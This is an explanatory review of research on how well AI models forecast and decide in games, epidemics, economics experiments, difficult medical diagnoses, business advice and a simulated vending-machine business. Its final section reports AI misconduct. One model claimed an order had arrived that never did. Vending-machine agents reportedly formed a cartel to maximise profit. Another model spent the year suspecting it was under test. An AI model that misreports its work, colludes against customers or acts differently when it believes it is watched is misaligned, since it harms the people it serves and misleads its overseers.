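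The real models performed similarly. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but in the main setting all eleven scored below zero on predicting their size. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60. The models overreacted to being told that something had changed, typically moving their forecasts about as far for a placebo as for a real edit.

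Much of this seems to come from not knowing the game. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol some tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, its score rose to 0.13. Even a forecaster with complete knowledge would score at most about 0.39, because of chance differences between the branches.

Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts of the game than Opus 5 and Sol, but gave worse advice. The researchers estimated that, in a test on 36 worlds, advice from Opus 5 and Sol improved another model's plans, while advice from Kimi K3 made them slightly worse. In one game, the model being advised had treated a possible defeat as certain. Opus 5 corrected this and had it spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities.

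These results don't show how well people would do. Li and colleagues had no human participants. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot in which ten members of the public forecast city counts, technologies and treasuries, without any edits. Even their averaged forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The task was demanding and new to them, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well practised players could do.

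### Stronger models and runaway growth

Some consequences take a long time to arrive, and a forecaster who is good at predicting the next step may be poor at predicting the twentieth. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied this in *Is Capability a Liability?*, using the same Freeciv benchmark, which they call FBSim. They didn't edit the games, so these are plain forecasts, but the forecasts reach much further ahead than most tournament questions do.

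Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory or number of cities 30 to 210 turns later. For each quantity it gave five numbers, including a middle estimate and a high one that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by accuracy and by general ability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

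More capable models forecast better at 30 turns (ρ = +0.67) but worse at 210 turns (ρ = −0.42). The second figure is uncertain (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), but the pattern across quantities supports it. The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often collapse in a war or a crisis, and slightly positive for the other two, one of which, the number of technologies, can never fall.

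To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infections grow exponentially until a public-health measure slows transmission, and then they fall. The language models saw only 60 days of the rise, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The more capable models again did worse (ρ = −0.62). As a control, Merrill and colleagues made series that rise in a straight line and then drop in the same way, and the more capable models did better on these (ρ = +0.61). An appendix instead says the control showed no correlation, but by either account the more capable models did not do worse when growth was linear.

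More capable models detect exponential growth sooner and extend it further. Their low estimates are about the same as those of less capable models, but their high estimates are much higher, and far too high if the growth stops. Given prices from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize" through a currency reform. It still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

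Hyperinflations, housing bubbles and the first waves of COVID-19 showed the reversal, but the researchers had picked them because their growth was known to have stopped. Measles is a fairer test because they used every usable season in the American states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. This gave 1,339 series, and the models saw the first 12 weeks of each. For forecasts two weeks ahead, ρ was +0.64, but it was −0.42 at 16 weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

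Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. When given the country and starting date, the more capable models became better at forecasting COVID-19 than the less capable ones. Context made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks when asked directly.

### Why yes-or-no questions miss it

Forecasting tournaments for AI rely heavily on yes-or-no questions, such as whether cases will exceed 500, and these can hide an enormous overestimate. Merrill and colleagues scored whole distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold $z$:

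$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

$F(z)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of $z$ or less, $y$ is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Here are two invented forecasts for an epidemic that ends up with 100 cases.

| Forecast | Brier score for "more than 500 cases?" | CRPS | Expected cases |
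|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on 100 cases, 20% on 1,000 | 0.04 | 36 | 280 |
| 90% on 100 cases, 10% on 100,000 | 0.01 | 999 | 10,090 |

The second forecaster answers the yes-or-no question better, but a hospital that ordered beds on her advice would waste a lot of money. Merrill and colleagues found that, for the four quantities prone to collapse, more capable models did worse on long-range forecasts when scored by the CRPS (ρ = −0.51). When the same forecasts were turned into yes-or-no answers, more capable models did better on the Brier score (ρ = +0.50).

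The weaker models probably scored well partly because they made low forecasts, so their scores aren't enough to conclude that they understand crashes better. A forecast of cases that is too low can miss by no more than the outcome itself, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. On measles at 16 weeks, the outcome should have fallen below a model's high estimate 90% of the time, but on average it did so only 21% of the time. Most high estimates were therefore too low, though the more capable models came closer to the right frequency.

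The study compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse. A person who drew a straight line through the early measles counts might beat the best model without understanding anything about epidemics. But the study does show that matching superforecasters on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting quantities that can grow explosively. It also weakens the assumption that a model able to outperform people on short-range questions will outperform them on long-range ones by becoming more capable in general. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, though, and newer ones may no longer have this fault.

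### Predicting experiments on people

Outside games, the closest thing to replaying the world with a different decision is a randomised experiment. Researchers choose at random who gets a treatment, so who gets it doesn't depend on anything else about them, and the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the treatment's effect. A forecast of that difference is a causal forecast that can be checked against the experiment's result.

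*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports an early large-scale test. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. For each experiment, they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would after seeing one version of the material or another. They took the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the model's prediction of the effect. Predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

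The journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), makes slightly more cautious claims. On 469 effects, GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and it remained accurate on studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. In 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, the correlations between its predictions and the results were lower, but comparable to those for experts' pooled forecasts.

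*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was only 0.07.

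A model released in 2023 could match the averaged answer of many people. The task suits a system trained on human text, because it involves predicting how people respond. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated answers can look realistic and still give wrong estimates of treatment effects.

Correlation is also a lenient measure. If three treatments raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though each prediction is three times too high. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. People do too, according to *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which examined human forecasts for 100 research projects. Expertise in the field didn't make forecasters more accurate, and the more confident ones were less accurate. A small group of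 "superforecasters" stood out, but GPT-4 matched pooled forecasts, not those of a group like that.

Newer models seem much better at predicting the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, whose results first appeared after the models' training data ended. There were 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of them, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is an error of about half a point.

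Many treatments do very little, so small errors are less impressive than they sound. Astra's mean squared error on those questions was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of the error comes from noise in the studies themselves. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting no effect.

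The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for every model except the oldest, the ranges contained it between about 75% and 83% of the time.

These forecasts were far better than those in Freeciv, where the models would have done better to predict no effect. Economists have run many trials of cash transfers, reminders and school programmes, and a model trained on reports of them has learned roughly how small the effects tend to be. Its training data presumably includes much less about what 500 gold does for a civilisation at turn 60. The economics questions may also have been unusually easy, because Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that closely matched the questions, and forecasts tended to be more accurate for plans with longer descriptions.

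GPT-4 had already matched pooled human forecasts on other experiments, so it's plausible that the best models now beat them. Vivalt's study can't confirm this because she had no human forecasters answer the questions.

### Policies without a coin toss

Most policies have no control group, so a tester has to estimate what would have happened without them. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for changes to Weibo Annotations, a system in which users of the Chinese social network Weibo add fact-checking notes to posts. A statistical model, fitted to activity before each change, projects how activity would have continued. The answer key records whether real activity was more than 20% above the projection, more than 20% below it, or in between, so an error in the projection can make the key wrong. Twelve people who know the system answered the same 40 questions as the language models, from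 the same materials. This is the right kind of comparison, but the questions come from only five policy changes, too few to say much about whether people or models are generally better at forecasting the effects of policies.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests models on 40 cases in which peer-reviewed research has estimated a policy's effect. The models could apply causal knowledge when the effect was what most people would expect, but failed when it was counterintuitive. This is the pattern to expect if models learn people's shared errors from human text.

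## Diagnosing difficult medical cases

Doctors also have to make decisions with partial evidence, and a biopsy or the later course of an illness often shows whether they were right. Much of their skill is in choosing what to find out next. Goldberg's clinicians never had to do that, because they received all 11 test scores at once. Most exams for medical AI don't test this skill either, because the AI gets a full description of the patient before making a diagnosis.

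Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft built a test that includes this choice (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). It uses 304 consecutive cases from a New England Journal of Medicine series that presents puzzling patients along with their final diagnoses. Doctors or AI systems start with two or three sentences about the patient. They can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which they can do only once.

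A language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the answers. It has the whole article but releases only the findings that a specific request would produce, so "blood work" is too vague to get a result. People often ask for tests that the patient's real doctors never ordered. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, which hinted that the request would not lead to the diagnosis. It now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies thought eight were questionable and none gave away the diagnosis.

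Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and most test prices come from a large American health system's list. A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

### Five roles and one patient

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a scaffold in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors.

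| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr Hypothesis | Ranks the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate those diseases |
| Dr Challenger | Looks for contradictory evidence and for tests that could refute the favourite |
| Dr Stewardship | Proposes cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
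| Dr Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

After a debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. It gives a diagnosis only if its certainty passes a threshold. The scaffold then prompts the panel to say whether it is sure and offers it more tests. The case ends when the panel repeats its diagnosis.

In June 2025 the researchers ran MAI-DxO on a case the day the journal published it, so the answer could not have been in the model's training data. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and swollen, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel asked 15 questions in three rounds. The answers showed, among other things, that she was unusually thirsty and that the thickening surrounded both kidneys. The panel ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the most likely diagnosis. Erdheim-Chester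 disease, a very rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the body's tissues, came second, and lymphoma came third.

The panel then ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4, which is often raised in the immune disorder. The level was normal. Dr Hypothesis is supposed to revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each disease's earlier probability by the chance of seeing this result if the patient has that disease, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

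$$P(d\,|\,\text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result}\,|\,d)\,P(d)}{\sum_{d'} P(\text{result}\,|\,d')\,P(d')}$$

The transcript gives only the rankings, but some made-up numbers show how one normal result could reorder them.

| Disease | Before the test | Chance of a normal result with this disease | After a normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 90% | 45% |
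| Lymphoma | 20% | 90% | 30% |

The panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and lymphoma to second. It ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the biopsy sample. All three pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, the correct diagnosis.

However, the Gatekeeper had made up the normal antibody level, the X-rays and what the biopsy looked like under the microscope. Only the mutation came from the article. A model that has the answer will probably invent textbook results, while real ones are often ambiguous. The doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper, but anyone who orders more tests gets more help from these clearer results.

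The scaffold saves money mainly by making the model ask questions before it orders tests. In another case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the scaffold, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

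### With and without reference books

In the 2025 study, 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience attempted the 56 most recent cases. They diagnosed 19.9% correctly, and the best doctor diagnosed 41%. The standard version of MAI-DxO, running on o3, diagnosed 83.9% of the same cases correctly.

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the cases were published online. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case, which is very little time for cases puzzling enough to be published.

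The version published in the journal Science in October 2026 let the doctors use reference materials and added 325 more typical cases from an emergency department's records. Microsoft announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores.

| | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points |
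|---|---|---|---|
| Published cases, 2025, no reference materials | 19.9% | 83.9% | 64 |
| Published cases, 2026, with reference materials | 36.1% | 83.2% | 47 |
| Emergency cases, 2026, with reference materials | 46.8% | 80.3% | 34 |

The doctors' score on the published cases nearly doubled. Other details of the comparison may have changed too, but the ban on references had probably inflated the AI's lead considerably. The remaining lead is still very large, and better access to facts is unlikely to explain all of it.

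Microsoft estimates that the tests MAI-DxO ordered in the 2026 study cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. In 2025, the doctors spent $2,963 per case. A version of MAI-DxO with a budget spent $2,396 and got 79.9% right, while the most accurate version got 85.5% right but spent $7,184. The most accurate version ran several panels separately and had another panel choose among their answers, so a group of doctors would be a fairer comparison than one doctor.

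Most of the lead over doctors comes from the underlying models. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the published cases at an estimated $8,400 each, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The scaffold added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. It helped some other models far more, raising Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69% and GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

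One reason may be that the scaffold makes a model keep a list of rival diagnoses. Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models are good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A poor list makes it much harder to choose the right next test.

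The scaffold made almost no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Microsoft replied that gains shrink as a system nears the highest possible score, and that the scaffold is meant to improve accuracy and cost together.

The answer key offers some support for the first part of that reply. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If a similar share of the unreviewed diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score only a little over 80%. The reviewed records may not be typical, and some corrections may have been too small to affect the marking. Still, this part of the test is partly agreement-scored, because the key records what the hospital's doctors concluded. The key for the published cases is more reliable, because a biopsy or a genetic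 test often settled the diagnosis.

### Which doctors, and which patients

The doctors in both the 2025 study and the 2026 comparison were generalists working alone. In practice they would refer most of these patients to specialists. MAI-DxO has therefore beaten the typical generalist and, in 2025, the best single generalist in the sample. Neither study compared it with a hospital team or with a specialist in the disease each patient turned out to have.

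Nori and colleagues accept this and ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital. They explain the result by arguing that no one can master all of medicine, while a language model combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This is Cunningham's specialization mechanism, in which a model learns each subject from the people who know it. It would account for a large lead over any single generalist even if the model reasoned no better than a specialist. Dominic King, who runs health care at Microsoft AI, answers more practically that demand for medical expertise is outgrowing supply. A patient who can't see a specialist gains a lot from a system that is only as good as one.

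Every published case also has a serious or unusual explanation, so the test can't measure how often a system finds disease in people who have nothing much wrong with them. Suppose a system recognises a rare disease in 99% of the people who have it, and wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of everyone else. If one patient in 10,000 has the disease, about 99 of every 100 people who receive the diagnosis don't have it. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they too include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis.

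Choosing a treatment takes more than the right diagnosis. A doctor also has to weigh a test's pain and risk, the wait for its result and the patient's wishes, which the prices in this simulation reflect only crudely. AI systems can also misjudge urgency. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* describes a study in Nature Medicine in which ChatGPT told a patient close to diabetic shock or respiratory failure to monitor the symptoms.

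### Real records and real patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026; abstract reprinted in Medical Brief) ran a test closer to ordinary practice. They gave OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, the records of randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The records had not been tidied up, and the model and two experienced doctors saw only what was known at each stage.

| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
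|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 50% | 55% |
| On admission to a ward | 81% | 70% | 79% |

The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. By the time patients were admitted, one of the two doctors had almost caught up, so a slightly better doctor might well have matched the model. We can't learn much about the best doctors from a comparison with only two.

The researchers don't think the results justify replacing doctors. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), they note that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor can also see and hear the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts it would have done as well with the records of a month-long hospital stay. The researchers also warn, in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), that a model can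 name the right disease and still recommend something unnecessary.

Between April and November 2025, 98 patients at a Boston primary care practice described a new problem in writing to AMIE, Google's conversational system, up to five days before seeing their doctor. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, though TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one invented statement and five conversations that needed a clarification.

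AMIE could not examine patients, order tests or read medical records. Its first suggestion was the eventual diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its first seven included the eventual diagnosis in 90%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the doctors'. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

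That is impressive for a system with so much less information, but the two sets of plans weren't fully independent. In at least 44 cases, the doctor had read AMIE's report before the appointment. Doctors said the report had helped them prepare in 33 of those cases and might have changed their approach in 25. These are only the doctors' impressions, and the study had no control group to show whether patients benefited. Microsoft plans to try MAI-DxO on consenting patients at the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, alongside their normal care.

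The best evidence from real patients concerns a different kind of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening by either radiologists using an AI system that reads X-ray images or two radiologists without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and AI did not increase false alarms. The trial scored screening against later outcomes, counting cancers that appeared between screenings as ones that screening had missed.

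Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. For every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, 74 were found at screening and 26 between screenings. By our calculation, an AI group of the same size had about 95 found at screening and 23 between. Screening with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared between screenings. Of the remaining 18 or so, some were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, when treatment might have been harder, and some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm.

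The trial tested radiologists and software together, so it can't show that the software reads X-rays better than a radiologist. We also can't assume that the radiologists improved on the software's judgement, because adding human judgement to a model's has lowered accuracy elsewhere, including in forecasts about new companies.

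## Executive and investment decisions

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on business decisions, with opposite results. In one, business specialists wrote far better answers to executives' questions than the best models did. In the other, the models were better than managers and investors at predicting which new products would attract money.

### How EuroExec marks an answer

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 questions about finance, marketing, general business and product management. Forty-seven specialists with experience in Europe wrote the questions, drawing on cases they had worked on, and spent more than 4,000 hours marking the answers. A typical question is about 200 words long and includes at least one obstacle. In a question about redundancies in Germany, for example, the obstacle might be the works council, an elected body of employees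 that the company has to consult.

Two specialists marked each answer without knowing who had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality. They then marked it against a checklist of 5 to 10 points that the question's author expected in a good answer, giving half credit for a partial match. Finally, they ranked the answers by preference. An answer counts as solved if its five scores average at least 3 and it earns at least 60% of the checklist credit.

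For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote ideal answers, which the markers judged blind alongside the models'.

| | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, the 33 questions | Checklist, the 33 | Rubric, the 33 | Ranked first, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question authors | – | 92% | 95% | 4.33 | 74% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 57% | 39% | 55% | 4.04 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 51% | 33% | 51% | 3.80 | 6% |
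| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 27% | 24% | 45% | 3.50 | 5% |

The headline comparison, 57% against 92%, uses different sets of questions. On the 33 that both answered, the gap is even wider.

In the paper's one marked example, the head of a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue wants a one-page memo for the supervisory board. The board wants revenue to grow 20% and profit margin to rise from 6% to 7% within five years, while debt stays within four times annual profit. The options are to open 300 stores in northern Italy, to form a joint venture with an Italian chain, or to automate the German stores and test 40 leased stores in Italy.

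A model that recommended automation correctly calculated that 300 new stores would push debt to about 5.5 times profit. But it relied on new stores and the Italian trial for at least €0.5 billion of the €2.4 billion in extra revenue, and gave no figures for either.

The checklist for this question has eight points. Any board would want some of them, such as the effect on revenue and profit. Others are hard to foresee in a one-page memo, such as a breakdown of spending for each of the five years and a comparison of labour costs with those of staying out of Italy. The markers gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points. Their rubric averages were 4.2 and 1.8, so one thought it was good and the other thought it was poor.

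Markers often disagreed. Across the benchmark, two markers' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29, and their checklist scores at 0.52. This disagreement matters less for ranking the models, because errors cancel over hundreds of questions. The ten harshest markers and the ten most lenient ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### The authors' advantage

The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists. Anyone who answers with the marking scheme in mind should earn close to full marks, so the 95% is weak evidence about the writers' judgement.

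Arnal and colleagues also selected questions in a way that worked against the models. Each question writer had to revise the question or its checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points on average. This took about 30 attempts. The filter removed a question about which European country a software company should enter, because the model had met 96% of its checklist. Most of the points on that checklist were for making a single choice, arguing for it consistently and staying within the budget. No similar filter removed questions that people answer badly.

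On the rubric, which depends less on each author's list, the experts led Fable 5 by only 0.29 points. The preference rankings are better evidence for the experts. Markers ranked the human answer first among seven 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance. But they had just marked the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences. A fairer test would ask other specialists to answer the questions without seeing the checklists.

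### Thirty crowdfunding projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study led from the University of Michigan, used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products still in development. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money when selected. They eventually raised between $10 and $481,926. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the amount raised so far.

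Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. Each model's 870 comparisons were used to rank the projects by number of wins. The researchers also pooled the choices of 346 managers, who made three comparisons each. Three investors, all students or recent graduates of a leading business school, ranked the 30 projects on paper in front of a camera.

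The main score is the rank correlation between a forecaster's ranking and the real one:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects and $d$ is how many places a project is from its true position. The table's third column gives the typical error (the square root of the average $d^2$). The last column shows how much the forecaster's top five raised, as a share of what the real top five raised.

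| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical error | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 6 places | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 places | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 places | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 places | 52% | under 50% |

The managers did badly overall, but their top five included both big winners, while the best investor's did not. Those two projects raised 78% of the money raised by the actual top five, so the last column mostly shows whether a forecaster's top five included both.

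Thirty projects are enough to show that Gemini did better than the pooled managers (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top scorer in a group that size has usually had some luck. On a second set of 26 projects, which no people forecast, its correlation fell to 0.63, while GPT-5 with extra reasoning reached about 0.69.

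The human side of the comparison is fairly weak. The managers earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and their consent form confusingly described accuracy as agreement with the crowd. Three business-school investors can't represent the best venture capitalists. The summaries also left out the pictures and design of each page, which backers can see.

It's unclear how much judgement the task requires. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products, and nine of the ten that raised the least were apps, websites or other software. By our calculation, a rule that only ranks physical products above software has a rank correlation of 0.63 with the results. We found this rule by looking at the outcomes, but it also scores 0.58 on the second set, not far below Gemini.

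Like Goldberg's clinicians, the managers and investors did worse than a very simple formula. The models presumably did better partly because they had learned what sells on crowdfunding sites. That is useful, but it may not help much in choosing between two software companies.

### Why adding a person lowered accuracy

When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation with the results fell from 0.74 to 0.67. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," Csaszar told Tech Times (*AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels*, 2026). The averaged ranking was still far better than the investor's, and it was worse than Gemini's because it gave both the same weight. This is consistent with the case for averaging, which is only that an average does at least as well as the typical member of a group.

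Let $r_A$ and $r_H$ be the correlations of the AI's and the human's rankings with the results, and $r_{AH}$ the correlation between the two rankings. An equal mixture then has a correlation of about

$$\frac{r_A + r_H}{\sqrt{2(1+r_{AH})}}$$

The investors' rankings correlated with the top models' rankings at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. With $r_{AH}$ at 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which matches the researchers' result. If the investor had been equally accurate but had correlated with Gemini at less than about 0.29, the mixture would have beaten Gemini.

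Csaszar and colleagues attribute this to noise in human judgement. Noise is part of the explanation, but the investor also seems to have had almost nothing to add. At a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives the investor only about 4% of the weight in the ideal mixture, which would barely improve on Gemini alone.

Mixing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, raised the correlation to 0.77, though the gain could be due to chance. Adding weaker models lowered it, much as Wilson found with teams of forecasting bots. Running the same model repeatedly hardly helps. If $n$ runs have errors that correlate at $r$, the runs are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones, so ten runs with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1. When the researchers ran four models ten times each, the average correlation with the results barely changed.

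The experiment combined finished rankings, so it can't show what happens when an investor reads a model's reasoning and then decides. One investor's opinions on 30 gadgets and apps are also a poor basis for a general rule against human involvement.

### Is it the marking or the task?

Model strength can't explain the opposite results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the investors on Kickstarter projects, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only 27% of EuroExec.

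The scoring methods probably explain much of the difference between the Kickstarter tournament's results and EuroExec's. The tournament scored predictions against actual outcomes, while EuroExec scored agreement with human judgements. If the tournament had used one investor's ranking as its answer key, that investor would have scored 1 and the top models no more than about 0.58. Csaszar had previously worked on a study that measured agreement, in which models' ratings of start-up pitches correlated at 0.52 with those of venture capitalists. Without data on outcomes, the study could not show whose ratings were better.

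But the tasks also differ, because an adviser can leave things out and a forecaster who has to choose A or B can't. The grocery memo recommended automating the German stores without mentioning job losses or the unions, although employees usually elect half of the supervisory board in German companies of that size. The memo lost marks on the checklist for this omission, which would have been serious in a real boardroom.

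The authors may also have known facts about the real cases that the questions left out, whereas everyone in the tournament read the same summaries. The models in EuroExec had no search engine and couldn't ask the client anything, conditions under which a human consultant would rarely give advice.

Reasoning was the models' worst rubric score and fit with local rules was among their better ones, so ignorance of those rules doesn't seem to have been their main problem. The size of the experts' lead seems to result from the marking, but omissions like the one in the grocery memo are reason to think that good specialists still give better advice.

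### A year with a vending machine

Both studies test one judgement at a time, but in a business, earlier decisions affect what someone can do later. A baker who spends too much on flour in January may be unable to repair her oven in March. Researchers test this kind of planning with simulated businesses, which now include online shops, a supermarket and a start-up.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, built the best-known simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that a person who played for five hours finished with $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218, but every model's worst run ended below the person's score. Early models sometimes failed completely. In one run that *BYOB* describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock, tried to close the business and then wrote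 complaints about still being charged the daily fee.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, haggles by email, sets prices and restocks its vending machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515.

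The human score of $844 can't be compared with this figure because it comes from the older version, and it is only one person's result. The simulation shows that models have improved greatly, but not whether they now run a vending machine better than a competent shopkeeper.

According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily all year and get good prices from suppliers. The weaker ones are often too trusting. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

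Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem. It spent the year suspecting that everything was a test and came only 12th, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It was being tested, but its suspicion still cost it money.

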